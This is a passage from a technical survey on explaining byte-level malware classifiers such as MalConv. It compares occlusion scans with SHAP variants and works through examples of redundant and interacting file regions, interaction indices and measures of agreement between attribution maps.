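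Most points on the line also don't correspond to any file. The midpoint between a call instruction and a zero byte is the average of their embedding vectors, which generally matches no byte, and this blending affects every position in the file at once. GradientSHAP therefore has the same weakness as integrated gradients, whose path can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the approximation, including independent features and roughly linear behaviour between baseline and input. Neither assumption is plausible for a deep network that reads machine code. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) treats expected gradients as separate from SHAP and traces them to cost-sharing, where economists call the method the Aumann-Shapley value. The method is coherent under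 that description, but the name GradientSHAP suggests a closer relation to the Shapley formula than the method has.

To make the results readable, Coull and Gardner merged neighbouring bytes whose values had the same sign and added up the values in each segment. The values can be added because the contribution of a group of bytes that moves along the line together equals the sum of its members' contributions. The segment boundaries are less reliable, since sampling noise can flip the sign of a value near zero and split a segment in two.

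### Which estimators match occlusion

None of these methods measures only the effect of removing one region from an otherwise intact file. However, some use the same value function as occlusion, so their results can be compared directly with an occlusion drop.

| Method | What replaces missing bytes | Relation to the occlusion drop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values or random orders | The same fill as in the scan | Same value function, averaged over all orders |
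| KernelSHAP on segments | One fill or background files | Same value function if the scan uses the same replacements |
| DeepSHAP | Reference or background files | Approximates such an average with rules for each layer |
| GradientSHAP | Blends of original and background embeddings | Different question |
| Conditional SHAP | Bytes that fit the visible part | Different question unless the scan uses the same conditional fill |

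According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. If KernelSHAP and occlusion use the same segments, fill and score, any difference beyond sampling error comes from interactions between segments. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses the Shapley residual, a related measure of what an additive description of the game leaves out. For interventional SHAP, the residuals reflect interactions in the model, and for conditional SHAP, they reflect dependence among the features. If GradientSHAP and a zero-fill scan disagree, the cause may be an interaction, the background, the blended inputs or the fill.

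### The 2026 criticism of SHAP for malware

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (September 2026) argue that SHAP explains a game that the analyst has chosen, and that this game need not correspond to malicious behaviour. They prove four lemmas, one about interventional SHAP and three about conditional SHAP.

Interventional SHAP creates inputs by combining features from two programs. The first lemma states that these hybrids follow a different distribution from real programs if groups of features depend on each other. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the classifier has to score combinations "that no real executable would exhibit". The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, since two distributions can differ without any combination being impossible. But impossible combinations are easy to imagine for these features,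 such as a valid DOS header with a byte histogram that contains no letter M.

The second lemma is about redundancy. Suppose that *m* features all encode the same property, such as packing, so exactly that any one of them reveals the rest. The classifier uses only the first. Under conditional SHAP, whichever feature arrives first moves the expected score from the average A to the file's score *s*, and later ones add nothing. Each feature arrives first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets

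(s − A) / m

If the average output is 0.5, the score is 0.9 and there are four such features, the difference of 0.4 is split equally and each feature gets 0.1. The feature that the classifier uses would get the full 0.4 if it were the only one. The other three get credit even though altering them would not change the output.

Perfect redundancy is not necessary. The third lemma considers a classifier that uses feature B and ignores feature R. If R carries information about B, conditional SHAP assigns R

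half of (the average score among files with this value of R − the average score of all files)

The fourth lemma follows from this formula because the difference can change sign when the data change. Suppose a classifier never uses a certain string, and its average output is 0.5 in each of two collections of files. If files with the string average 0.8 in the first collection, the string gets an attribution of +0.15. If they average 0.3 in the second, the same string in the same file gets −0.10.

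### The duplicate-feature experiment

Mohseni and colleagues used three public collections, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. The data are tables of features computed from PE files, such as byte histograms, entropy, string statistics, header fields and imports. The detectors are LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees. Both have an area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well scores separate the classes) of 0.990 on EMBER-2018.

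The features were far from independent. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, histograms, strings and entropy formed a correlated cluster. In EMBER-2024, the main pattern was synergy, with headers, imports, signature data and data directories being most informative in combination.

For the redundancy test, the team added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measured how much SHAP credit the originals lost. The second lemma predicts a 50% loss when each feature has one copy. Across 20 pairs with LightGBM, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, and the copies received 2.262. As the number of copies rose to 100, the loss for LightGBM settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. Losses for XGBoost were erratic, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some feature groups lost more than 80%, while others gained credit. Detection performance did not change.

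The close match at 50% is weaker support for the lemma than it appears, because the lemma assumes a classifier that never uses the copies. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how tree learners choose among identical features when making splits, which happens only in training. If they retrained the trees with the copies included, the new model used the originals less, and interventional SHAP would report the same shift. TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP algorithm for trees, gives no credit to a feature that appears in no split, so the originals would have lost no credit if the model had ignored the copies.

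The results with more copies support the same conclusion. If the extra copies duplicate the same features, the loss should be 1 − 1/m, or 90% for ten equivalent features, but LightGBM's loss levelled off near 50%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that extra copies enter few or no splits, in which case the credit depends on which features the trees use and not on the redundancy in the data. The experiment does show that an attribution can depend heavily on which of several equivalent features a learner happens to select. For the third and fourth lemmas, the team measured the dependence that makes the effects possible, but did not show an unused feature receiving credit or changing sign.

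### What carries over to raw bytes

SHAP can create unrealistic inputs from both tabular features and raw bytes. A hybrid row in a table can be inconsistent, because features such as a histogram and an entropy value summarise the same bytes. A hybrid of raw bytes is always a possible file, but often a broken one, with headers that point to the wrong places. Occlusion has this problem to a lesser degree because each copy differs from the original in only one window, whereas SHAP also uses copies made almost entirely of replacement bytes.

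Another difficulty with raw bytes is that the same offset can mean different things in different files. In a table, a column such as "number of imports" has the same meaning in every row, but offset 300,000 can contain code in one program and part of an icon in another. Replacing bytes with those at the same offset in a background file therefore compares unrelated things, except near the start of the file, where the format fixes much of the layout.

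The lemmas about conditional SHAP hold for any features, so in principle they apply to bytes. How severe the effects are depends on whether the players are single bytes or larger segments. If each byte is a player, the letters of a function name largely determine one another, and conditional SHAP would spread the credit across all of them. Two-kilobyte segments rarely determine each other exactly, so an even split into *m* parts is less likely. Weaker statistical links remain, such as those between an import table and the code that uses it, and these are enough for the third and fourth lemmas to apply.

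These effects do not explain oddities in Coull and Gardner's SHAP values. GradientSHAP draws its background without conditioning on the visible bytes, and it gives no credit to a byte that the network ignores, because the gradient for that byte is zero. KernelSHAP with background files also gives such a byte no credit, apart from sampling error.

Occlusion avoids the third and fourth problems even with a conditional fill. Shapley values credit the unused feature only in orders where it is added before the feature that the classifier uses. In an occlusion scan, everything else is present, so hiding an unused region changes nothing. Redundancy is a worse problem for occlusion, however, because under the conditions of the second lemma, a perfect conditional fill would restore the used feature from its copies. Hiding that feature would then cause no drop, whereas its Shapley value would be a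 share of 1/m.

### The case for SHAP

The Shapley value considers many coalitions, so it can credit regions that can replace each other, which removing one region at a time may miss. Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit in a similar way. They told 52 participants about three men who earned money according to the highest number of questions any of them answered correctly. The men got five, four and none right and earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas removing one man at a time gives $1, $0 and $0. In this and a second task, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Paying for the highest score resembles MalConv's max pooling, but people's sense of fairness about money is limited evidence for which attribution best explains a detector.

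The two versions have drawn more criticism. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both introduce serious issues, because conditional SHAP needs an additional model of how the features are related and interventional SHAP uses inputs outside the data distribution. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that the versions answer different questions. Interventional SHAP is true to the model and credits only the features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data and also credits features that carry the same information.

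Their first example is a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This result nearly follows from the definition, since changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change its prediction, but a rejected applicant does need to know which changes would lower the predicted risk.

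The second example uses gene activity in leukaemia patients. The team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Mohseni and colleagues count this spreading as a failure, but it helped here. A different linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes did about as well with interventional SHAP. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional estimates.

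Credit for an unused feature can also be informative. In a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave the index importance through correlated features such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues point out that this can reveal indirect reliance on a deliberately excluded sensitive feature. Such credit does not violate Shapley's rule about zero contributions. Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey that the rule applies to the game, and in the conditional game, learning the value of an unused feature changes the expected score.

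Mohseni and colleagues still recommend SHAP as a limited diagnostic, with an explicit data distribution and checks by domain experts. They object that it explains a classifier and not malicious behaviour, but the same is true of occlusion. An analyst who wants to know why a particular detector flagged a file needs an explanation that is true to the model. For byte-level classifiers, that means interventional SHAP with replacements that the analyst can also use in an occlusion scan.

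## Redundant and interacting regions

Each drop in an occlusion scan depends on the rest of the file as well as the hidden region. The drop is small if another region supplies the same evidence, and large if the other evidence is useless without the hidden bytes.

### Three games with two regions

Suppose a score depends on two regions, A and B. It is 0.1 with both hidden and 0.9 with both present. What an occlusion scan finds then depends on the score with only one region present:

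| Game | Score with one region | Drops for A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either region suffices | 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Contributions add | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The Shapley values are equal because the middle score cancels out. Call it *s*. The region that returns first changes the score by s − 0.1, and the one that returns second changes it by 0.9 − s. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so its value is

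½ × (s − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − s) = 0.4

for any *s*. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the general form of this result to estimate Shapley values from fewer samples. They depend only on the odd part of the value function, the part that changes sign when the present and missing regions swap places. With two regions, the odd part contains v(A and B) − v(none) and v(A) − v(B). The sum v(A) + v(B) is the only thing that differs between the three games, and it has no effect.

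When either region is enough on its own, occlusion misses evidence that SHAP assigns credit to. The occlusion map is flat, as it would be if the classifier ignored both regions. However, SHAP gives the same values for all three games, while occlusion gives a different result for each. An analyst who wants to know whether the score would hold without region A can tell from the drop in score when A is occluded, but not from A's Shapley value.

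In a two-region game, each drop equals the Shapley value plus half of the interaction

I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

which is −0.8 when either region suffices, 0 when contributions add and 0.8 when both are needed.

Features with equal attributions often have such differences. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect on its own with its effect in the presence of the other features. The models were random forests trained on four tabular datasets on insurance charges, wine, housing and bicycle hire. Oh labelled a feature "redundant" if the others made up for its absence, "amplified" if they strengthened its effect and "gated" if they switched its effect off. Among pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values, 45% to 57% had different labels. This analysis included only the 812 of 3,360 cases in which the feature mattered and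 the label was reliable.

Measuring probabilities instead of logits can also make evidence look redundant. Suppose the logit is −2 with both regions hidden and each region adds 6. The contributions are additive, so hiding either region lowers the logit from 10 to 4. The probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.982, although hiding both regions would lower it to 0.119. On the probability scale, either region therefore seems to be enough on its own.

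### Winners and runners-up in MalConv

Max pooling creates redundancy in the original MalConv. The blocks that determine the score make up at most about 3% of a 2 MB input. The rest can still matter, because when the block with a filter's strongest response is occluded, max pooling selects the next strongest response instead.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, recorded the winning blocks for 200 malicious programs. On average, 79% of the winning blocks were in the first 0.5 MB, although only 55% of the programs were smaller than that. If all the winning blocks in the smaller programs were in that range, about half of those in the larger programs were too.

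To work out the effect of a window, define three numbers for each filter *k*. The first, m(k), is the highest response in the intact file. The highest response among the blocks outside the window is o(k), and the highest among the blocks that now contain fill is q(k). After occlusion, the pooled value is the larger of o(k) and q(k), so it has fallen by

Δ(k) = m(k) − max(o(k), q(k))

If the final layer is a single weighted sum with weights w(k), the drop in the logit is

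D = the sum of w(k) × Δ(k) over all 128 filters

The drop is exactly zero if every filter keeps its maximum. This requires, for each filter k, a block outside the window that reaches m(k) and a fill that doesn't exceed it. If the file already ends in a block of padding, filling whole blocks with padding can't exceed m(k). The drop is then zero for any window that contains no winning block, or whose winning blocks all have exact duplicates outside the window. The drop can also be zero if changes in several filters happen to cancel.

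This gives another test for the scan. A program of 1,000,000 bytes has 999 windows of 2,000 bytes at a stride of 1,000. Each block lies in at most two windows, so the 128 winning blocks can affect at most 256 windows. With padding as the fill, at least 743 of the score drops must be exactly zero.

Suppose that one filter with a weight of 1 responds to block 40 with 5.0, to block 900 with 4.8 and to everything else with at most 1.0. Hiding only block 40 lowers the logit by 0.2, because the filter's largest response is then 4.8, at block 900. Hiding only block 900 has no effect, but hiding both lowers the logit by 4.0. A scan that hides one block at a time would therefore show drops of 0.2 and 0, whereas the Shapley values would be 2.1 for block 40 and 1.9 for block 900.

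A fill creates a new maximum if q(k) is greater than m(k). If the fill in this example produces a response of 5.5, the logit rises by 0.5 and the drop is −0.5, even if the window contains neither block. For a filter with a negative weight, a new maximum lowers the logit and produces a positive drop that looks like evidence of malware. Neither drop gives any information about the bytes that the window hides.

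For any single filter, hiding two separate windows together changes the maximum by at least as much as the two individual changes combined, because at most one of the windows can contain the only position that reaches the maximum. A single filter can therefore produce redundancy, where either region is enough, but it can't make the output depend on both regions being present. That dependence requires a further nonlinear step, such as an additional layer after pooling or the sigmoid that produces the probability.

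Global channel gating also makes such combinations possible. Raff and colleagues explain its purpose with the earlier example of encryption and file-access code. In a gated network, hiding the file-access code can weaken the response to encryption code a megabyte away. The drop in score then appears at the file-access code, although part of the evidence is in the encryption code.

A gradient calculated at the intact file also misses the runners-up, because only the winning blocks affect the output and the gradient is exactly zero everywhere else.

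### The blind spot of the halving search

The halving search that Fleshman and colleagues used in 2018 hides far more of the file at once, but it also fails if redundant evidence lies in both halves. Suppose a 1,000,000-byte file has region A in its first half and region B in its second, and either region alone is enough for a score of 0.9. Hiding the first half leaves B, and hiding the second leaves A, so both altered copies score 0.9.

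When the two halves tie, the printed pseudocode continues in the right half and restores the left half, including A. This keeps the score at 0.9, so every later comparison is also a tie, and the search ends at the last 1,953 bytes of the file, whatever they contain. Breaking ties at random would lead to an arbitrary region instead.

If both regions are in the same half, the search chooses that half correctly but fails once a split separates them. If both regions are needed, the first round is also a tie because each copy scores 0.1, but either choice leads to a region that matters. The search finds one region and does not report the other.

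Recording the score in each round reveals this failure without extra computation. In the MalConv example, hiding the first half of the file removes blocks 40 and 900 and lowers the logit by 4.0. The next split separates the two blocks, and hiding either part lowers the logit by at most 0.2. Such a sharp decrease in the effect means that the two parts have a much larger effect together than either has alone.

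### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is sufficient if it can produce the verdict alone, and necessary if the verdict does not hold without it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes these definitions precise with a tolerance ε. A region is sufficient if replacing everything else gives an average score within ε of the intact input's score. It is necessary if replacing only that region brings the average score within ε of the score for an input with everything replaced.

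With a tolerance of 0.05, each region is sufficient but not necessary in the game where either suffices, and necessary but not sufficient in the game where both are needed. In the game where contributions add, each region is neither, although it accounts for half of the rise in the score.

Ordinary occlusion tests for necessity. To test for sufficiency, the scan's mirror image keeps one window and hides the rest. The gain of window *j* is

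G(j) = f(only window j intact) − f(fill everywhere)

Each region's gain in the three games is 0.8, 0.4 and 0, respectively. A region with a drop of 0 and a gain of 0.8 has a substitute, whereas both values are 0 for a region that the classifier ignores. For the 1,000,000-byte program in the earlier worked example, the mirror scan needs 976 copies plus one made entirely of fill.

Neither scan can replace the other. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that "x is necessary for y" means the same as "y is sufficient for x" in logic, but not when x and y are cause and effect. A cause is tested for sufficiency by considering whether adding it would produce the outcome in a case where both are absent, and for necessity by considering whether removing it would prevent the outcome in a case where both are present.

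The file of pure fill is an essential control, because if a detector already classifies that file as malware, every window will appear sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) allows for a similar problem. It measures a feature's sufficiency by holding it fixed while varying the others, and compares the result with what happens when all features can vary, because even varying all of them does not always change the verdict.

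A window that is sufficient alone can also stop being sufficient when more of the file is visible. A copy of the file may score 0.9 with only that window visible but 0.4 when a digital signature is visible too, until further evidence of malware raises the score again. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls a region "super sufficient" only if every larger set of features that contains it is also sufficient. Checking this for one window out of 489 would take 2⁴⁸⁸ copies.

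Both scans can miss the same evidence. Suppose a file has three regions, and the classifier scores it 0.9 if any two are present and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one region leaves the other two, so every drop is 0. Keeping only one region gives the same score as keeping none, so every gain is also 0. The Shapley values are still about 0.27 each, because they also count the increase from adding a second region to the first.

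The mirror scan's copies consist almost entirely of fill, so an ordinary classifier's scores for them may be unreliable. The chunk-based detectors of Gibert and colleagues avoid this problem because their networks learn to classify chunks separately. The chunk predictions already form a sufficiency map, so no extra queries are needed. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, includes MalConv variants of this type. One chunk's vote does not depend on the others, so the vote count is additive, but the final majority decision is not.

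### Hiding several windows

Redundant evidence shows up when a scan hides all of its copies together. The difficulty is choosing which windows to combine. For the same 1,000,000-byte program, the main options require these numbers of altered copies:

| Method | Copies |
|---|---|
| Every pair of the 975 full-size windows | 474,825 |
| Every pair of the 489 non-overlapping windows | 119,316 |
| Headers, six sections and overlay, one at a time | 8 |
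| Every pair of these eight parts | 28 |
| Greedy hiding, ten rounds with 489 windows | 4,845 |
| One elimination pass through 489 windows | 489 |
| Two single-window scans, then pairs among 12 windows | 1,045 |

If D(i, j) is the drop from hiding windows *i* and *j* together, their interaction is

I(i, j) = D(i) + D(j) − D(i, j)

For blocks 40 and 900 in the MalConv example, this is 0.2 + 0 − 4.0 = −3.8. A negative value usually indicates redundant evidence of malware, but the sign alone is not enough to identify redundancy. If either of two regions suffices to make a file look harmless, hiding one changes nothing and hiding both raises the malware score by 0.8. The interaction is then +0.8, the same as when two regions are both needed as evidence of malware. The individual drops distinguish the two cases because they are zero in the first and positive in the second.

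The word "redundancy" also has different meanings. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes a test on a biology model that took eight sets of three internal features and switched off the features in each set in all seven combinations. The test built on an earlier study of 20 pairs, in which the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy. In the two-region games, however, that pattern appears when both regions are needed, where the joint drop is 0.8 and the separate drops add up to 1.6. If either region is enough on its own, the joint drop is larger than the sum.

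Even testing every pair of windows can miss redundant regions. If any one of three windows is enough to produce the score, hiding two of them leaves it unchanged. Testing every group of three among 975 windows would take about 154 million occluded copies of the file.

Hiding whole sections needs very few copies of the file and reveals redundancy within a section, however many substitutes the section contains. It does not reveal a substitute in another section or show where in a section the evidence lies. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) proposes masks that follow PE sections for training image-based malware classifiers, but does not test them. The square masks it tested, which were positioned by image saliency, did not improve classification on its malware images.

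Hiding groups of regions is also useful when the fill depends on the visible bytes. *LUCID* (2026), which scores features by replacing them with values that fit the rest of the input, gives the example of temperature and season. Each limits the plausible values of the other, so replacing either alone may hardly change a prediction, and both can score low even though they matter jointly. If a file contains two copies of a pattern, hiding both stops a generative fill from restoring one from the other.

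Greedy hiding begins with an ordinary scan, hides the window with the largest drop, and repeats the scan with that window still hidden. In the MalConv example, the first round finds block 40. Hiding block 40 raises the drop at block 900 from 0 to 3.8, so the second round finds block 900. If two regions are perfect substitutes, however, all the drops in the first round may be zero, which leaves no basis for choosing a window to hide.

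An elimination pass works even when regions are redundant. It hides each window in turn and restores it only if the score falls more than a set tolerance below the intact file's score. If either A or B suffices and the pass reaches A first, it hides A and keeps B. The remaining windows form a sufficient set, but not the only one, since starting from the other end of the file would have kept A instead. As the pass proceeds, more and more of the classifier's input is fill.

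Oh's two-stage method reduces the number of pairs to test by ranking features by the difference between their effects alone and in context, then testing only pairs among the top 12. This ranking suits redundant windows, which can have large gains and no drops. Choosing the 12 windows with the largest drops would exclude them. The method can still miss the case in which any two of three regions suffice, because every drop and gain is then zero.

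An analyst with access to the original MalConv's weights can avoid most of these queries by reusing stored block responses. Listing the blocks with the highest responses for each filter shows which blocks can replace each other.

### Shapley interaction indices

Pairwise hiding measures an interaction while all the other windows are visible. A Shapley interaction index averages the same kind of difference over many coalitions. For regions *i* and *j* and a coalition T that contains neither, the difference is

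v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

With *d* regions, the Shapley interaction index weights each difference by |T|! × (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. With two regions, T is empty and the weight is 1, so the index is −0.8, 0 and 0.8 for the three games and distinguishes them, which Shapley values cannot do. For a program divided into eight parts, the 256 scores needed for exact Shapley values are also enough to compute every interaction index.

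An interaction index doesn't fully explain how two features work together. Oh gives two cases with the same pairwise value of −0.25. In one, either feature is enough and both are present, while in the other, both are needed but one is absent, so the one present is switched off. In tests on models with known mechanisms, the sign and size of the interaction never distinguished these cases. Oh's labels, which also use what the remaining features achieve alone, identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the switched-off ones. Similar rules applied to Shapley interactions worked about as well.

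With hundreds of windows, the indices have to be estimated. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter and designing the masks so that these can be recovered. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately, whereas SPEX identifies their combination. It reproduced language models' outputs for partly masked texts up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods did.

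*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs. They found that when a group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups of the same features usually have strong effects too, a pattern that decision trees learn well. Their tests used two to eight times n × log₂(n) masks for *n* features, or about 8,700 to 35,000 masked copies for 489 windows. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by a linear model without interactions.

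*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which also fits trees. It calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 data sets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. The correction becomes noisy when there are many features, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30, or for budgets that are very large relative to the number of features.

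These experiments used tables, text, images and graphs rather than raw files, so we don't yet know whether a byte-level classifier's interactions are sparse enough for the same methods. The closest evidence comes from Mohseni and colleagues, who found synergy between headers, imports and other feature groups in EMBER-2024, with about 0.20 bits for the strongest pairs.

Redundancy across many windows would be especially hard to detect with random masks. If any one of ten windows suffices, the score changes only when a mask hides all ten. ProxySPEX samples all masks with equal probability, so only one mask in 1,024 does this. ProxySHAP normally gives every coalition size the same probability, which raises the rate to one in 11.

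## Comparing an occlusion map with SHAP values

When regions of a file are redundant or interact, their occlusion drops differ from their Shapley values even if both are calculated correctly. Comparing the two measures can therefore reveal regions that replace or depend on each other, as long as the calculations are otherwise the same.

### Setting up the comparison

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for cases in which two attribution methods disagree. An analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's sampling error against a run with more samples. Only a difference that survives these checks is a real disagreement. For a byte-level classifier, this leads to the following steps:

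1. Use the same file and the same trained model for both methods, with the logit as the output.
2. Divide the file into windows that do not overlap and that line up with the blocks the network reads. These windows are the players for SHAP and the windows of the scan.
3. Choose one fill for both. If SHAP averages over background files, the scan has to average over the same files at the same offsets.
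4. Score the intact file, a file of pure fill, and one occluded copy per window.
5. Estimate the windows' Shapley values with random orders or KernelSHAP, and repeat the estimate with a different random seed.
6. Compare the signed values in logits, without rescaling either map.

An existing scan with a stride of half a window contains most of the drops needed. In the 1,000,000-byte example, taking every second window gives 488 of the 489 non-overlapping windows, and one more query covers the last 576 bytes.

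Occlusion drops and Shapley values can be compared directly when they are computed with the same windows, fill and output, because both are then differences in logits. If the score is also additive, they are equal. Practitioners often avoid comparing values across methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them thought that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for instance, returns regression coefficients, while SHAP returns Shapley values.

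The signs matter when summing SHAP values over a window because a negative value is evidence for the harmless class, and because absolute values accumulate noise. Suppose the SHAP values in a 2,048-byte window are independent sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 logits. The signed values add up to 0, give or take about 0.05. The absolute values add up to about 1.6, which could make an irrelevant window look like one of the most important in the file.

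### From byte values to window values

Some SHAP results, such as those in Coull and Gardner's study, exist only for single bytes. The sum of these values over a window can differ from the Shapley value of the window as one player. If a rise of 1 in the score requires three bytes together, as with the segments in the earlier example, each byte gets 1/3. Two of them therefore sum to 2/3, but they get 1/2 when treated as a single player. Hiding the two together lowers the score by 1.

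The general rule follows from splitting the value function into one term per group of bytes:

v(A) = v(none) + the sum of Δ(S) over every non-empty group S inside A

Here Δ(S) is what the complete group S adds beyond the contributions of all smaller groups in it. With the three bytes, Δ is 1 for the full group and 0 for every smaller one. The three possible values for a window W are then:

| Value for window W | Formula |
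|---|---|
| Sum of its bytes' Shapley values | The sum of Δ(S) × the fraction of S that lies in W |
| Shapley value of W as one player | The sum of Δ(S) / the number of windows that S touches, over all S that touch W |
| Score drop | The sum of Δ(S) over all S that touch W |

A window's summed byte SHAP values, its own Shapley value and its occlusion drop are equal if every group with a non-zero Δ lies inside a single window. They differ when a pattern crosses a window boundary, even if all three are computed correctly. Suppose that a 100-byte pattern adds 1 to the logit only if it is complete, and that 90 of its bytes lie in one window and 10 in the next. The summed byte values are then 0.9 and 0.1, each window's Shapley value is 0.5, and occluding either window lowers the logit by 1.

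The best way to compare the two is to calculate SHAP values with each window as a single player. GradientSHAP does not allow this because it assigns values to individual bytes, which are then summed over each window. A difference between that sum and the drop in the classifier's score when the window is occluded may therefore come from the method rather than the file.

### An example with six windows

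Suppose a file has six windows and a file of pure fill has a logit of −2.0. Window 1 always adds 2.0, and window 6 always subtracts 0.5. Window 2 alone adds 3.0 and window 3 alone adds 2.6, but together they add only 3.0 because they contain similar evidence. Window 4 alone adds 0.2 and window 5 alone adds nothing, but together they add 1.6. The intact file therefore has a logit of 4.1.

| Window | Shapley value | Score drop | Difference |
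|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 6.1, the difference in score between the intact file and pure fill, while the occlusion drops add up to 4.9. For windows 1 and 6, which act independently, the two methods agree exactly.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove why. If two attribution methods replace missing features in the same way, the difference between their values for a feature consists only of interaction terms. For occlusion and Shapley values, the theorem gives

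D(i) − φ(i) = the sum of (1 − 1/|S|) × Δ(S) over every group S of two or more windows that contains *i*

Interactions between two windows have a weight of 1/2 in the difference between occlusion and SHAP values, and interactions among three have a weight of 2/3. In the example, Δ is −2.6 for windows 2 and 3 and 1.4 for windows 4 and 5, which produces the differences of −1.3 and 0.7. A difference of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel.

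### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of windows and *d* is the difference between a window's two ranks. Four of the six windows in the example differ by two places, so the sum is 16 and ρ is 0.54. Ranking by absolute size lowers it to 0.14, because window 6 then moves ahead of windows 2 and 3 in the occlusion order.

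In a real file, irrelevant windows can dominate the rank correlation. Suppose that ten of 489 windows raise the score, and that both methods put those ten first and in the same order. The other 479 have an occlusion drop of exactly 0, but sampling noise gives each of them a slightly different SHAP value. The rank correlation is then only 0.25, although the methods agree on everything important. It is better to calculate the correlation only for windows whose value exceeds the noise in at least one of the maps.

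The overlap of the top *k* windows avoids this problem. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement and define it as the number of features in both top-*k* lists, divided by *k*. They rank features by absolute value. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. In the example, the top three are windows 1, 2 and 3 for SHAP and windows 1, 4 and 5 for occlusion, so all four measures give 1/3. Their pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, here 11 of 15.

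If the top k of n windows were chosen at random, the average overlap would be k/n. For the top ten of 489 windows that is 2%, so an overlap of 50% would be far above chance. For the top three of six it is 50%, so the overlap of 1/3 in the example is below chance.

Deletion and insertion curves use the classifier's own scores to evaluate a ranking of windows by importance. A deletion curve starts with the intact file, hides the windows in order of importance and plots the score after each step. An insertion curve starts with a file that is entirely fill and restores the windows in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace both curves to the paper that introduced RISE, an attribution method based on random masks. Formby and colleagues still used them in 2026, treating a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve as better.

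The deletion curves for the example are:

| Windows hidden | SHAP order | Occlusion order | Average of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the areas under the deletion curves are −0.18 for the SHAP order, 0.29 for the occlusion order and 1.28 for a random order. The SHAP order also does best on the insertion curves, where the areas are 2.48, 2.01 and 1.28 respectively. After two steps, the occlusion order has lowered the score more than the SHAP order, but it falls behind in the third step because hiding window 5 has no effect once window 4 is hidden. Greedy hiding takes windows 1, 4, 2 and 3 first and gives an area of −0.21, which is better than either fixed order.

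A good deletion curve therefore shows that an order works well for hiding parts of the file cumulatively, but not that each value is right. The curves also depend on the fill and include copies that are mostly fill, a problem ROAR tries to solve by retraining the classifier.

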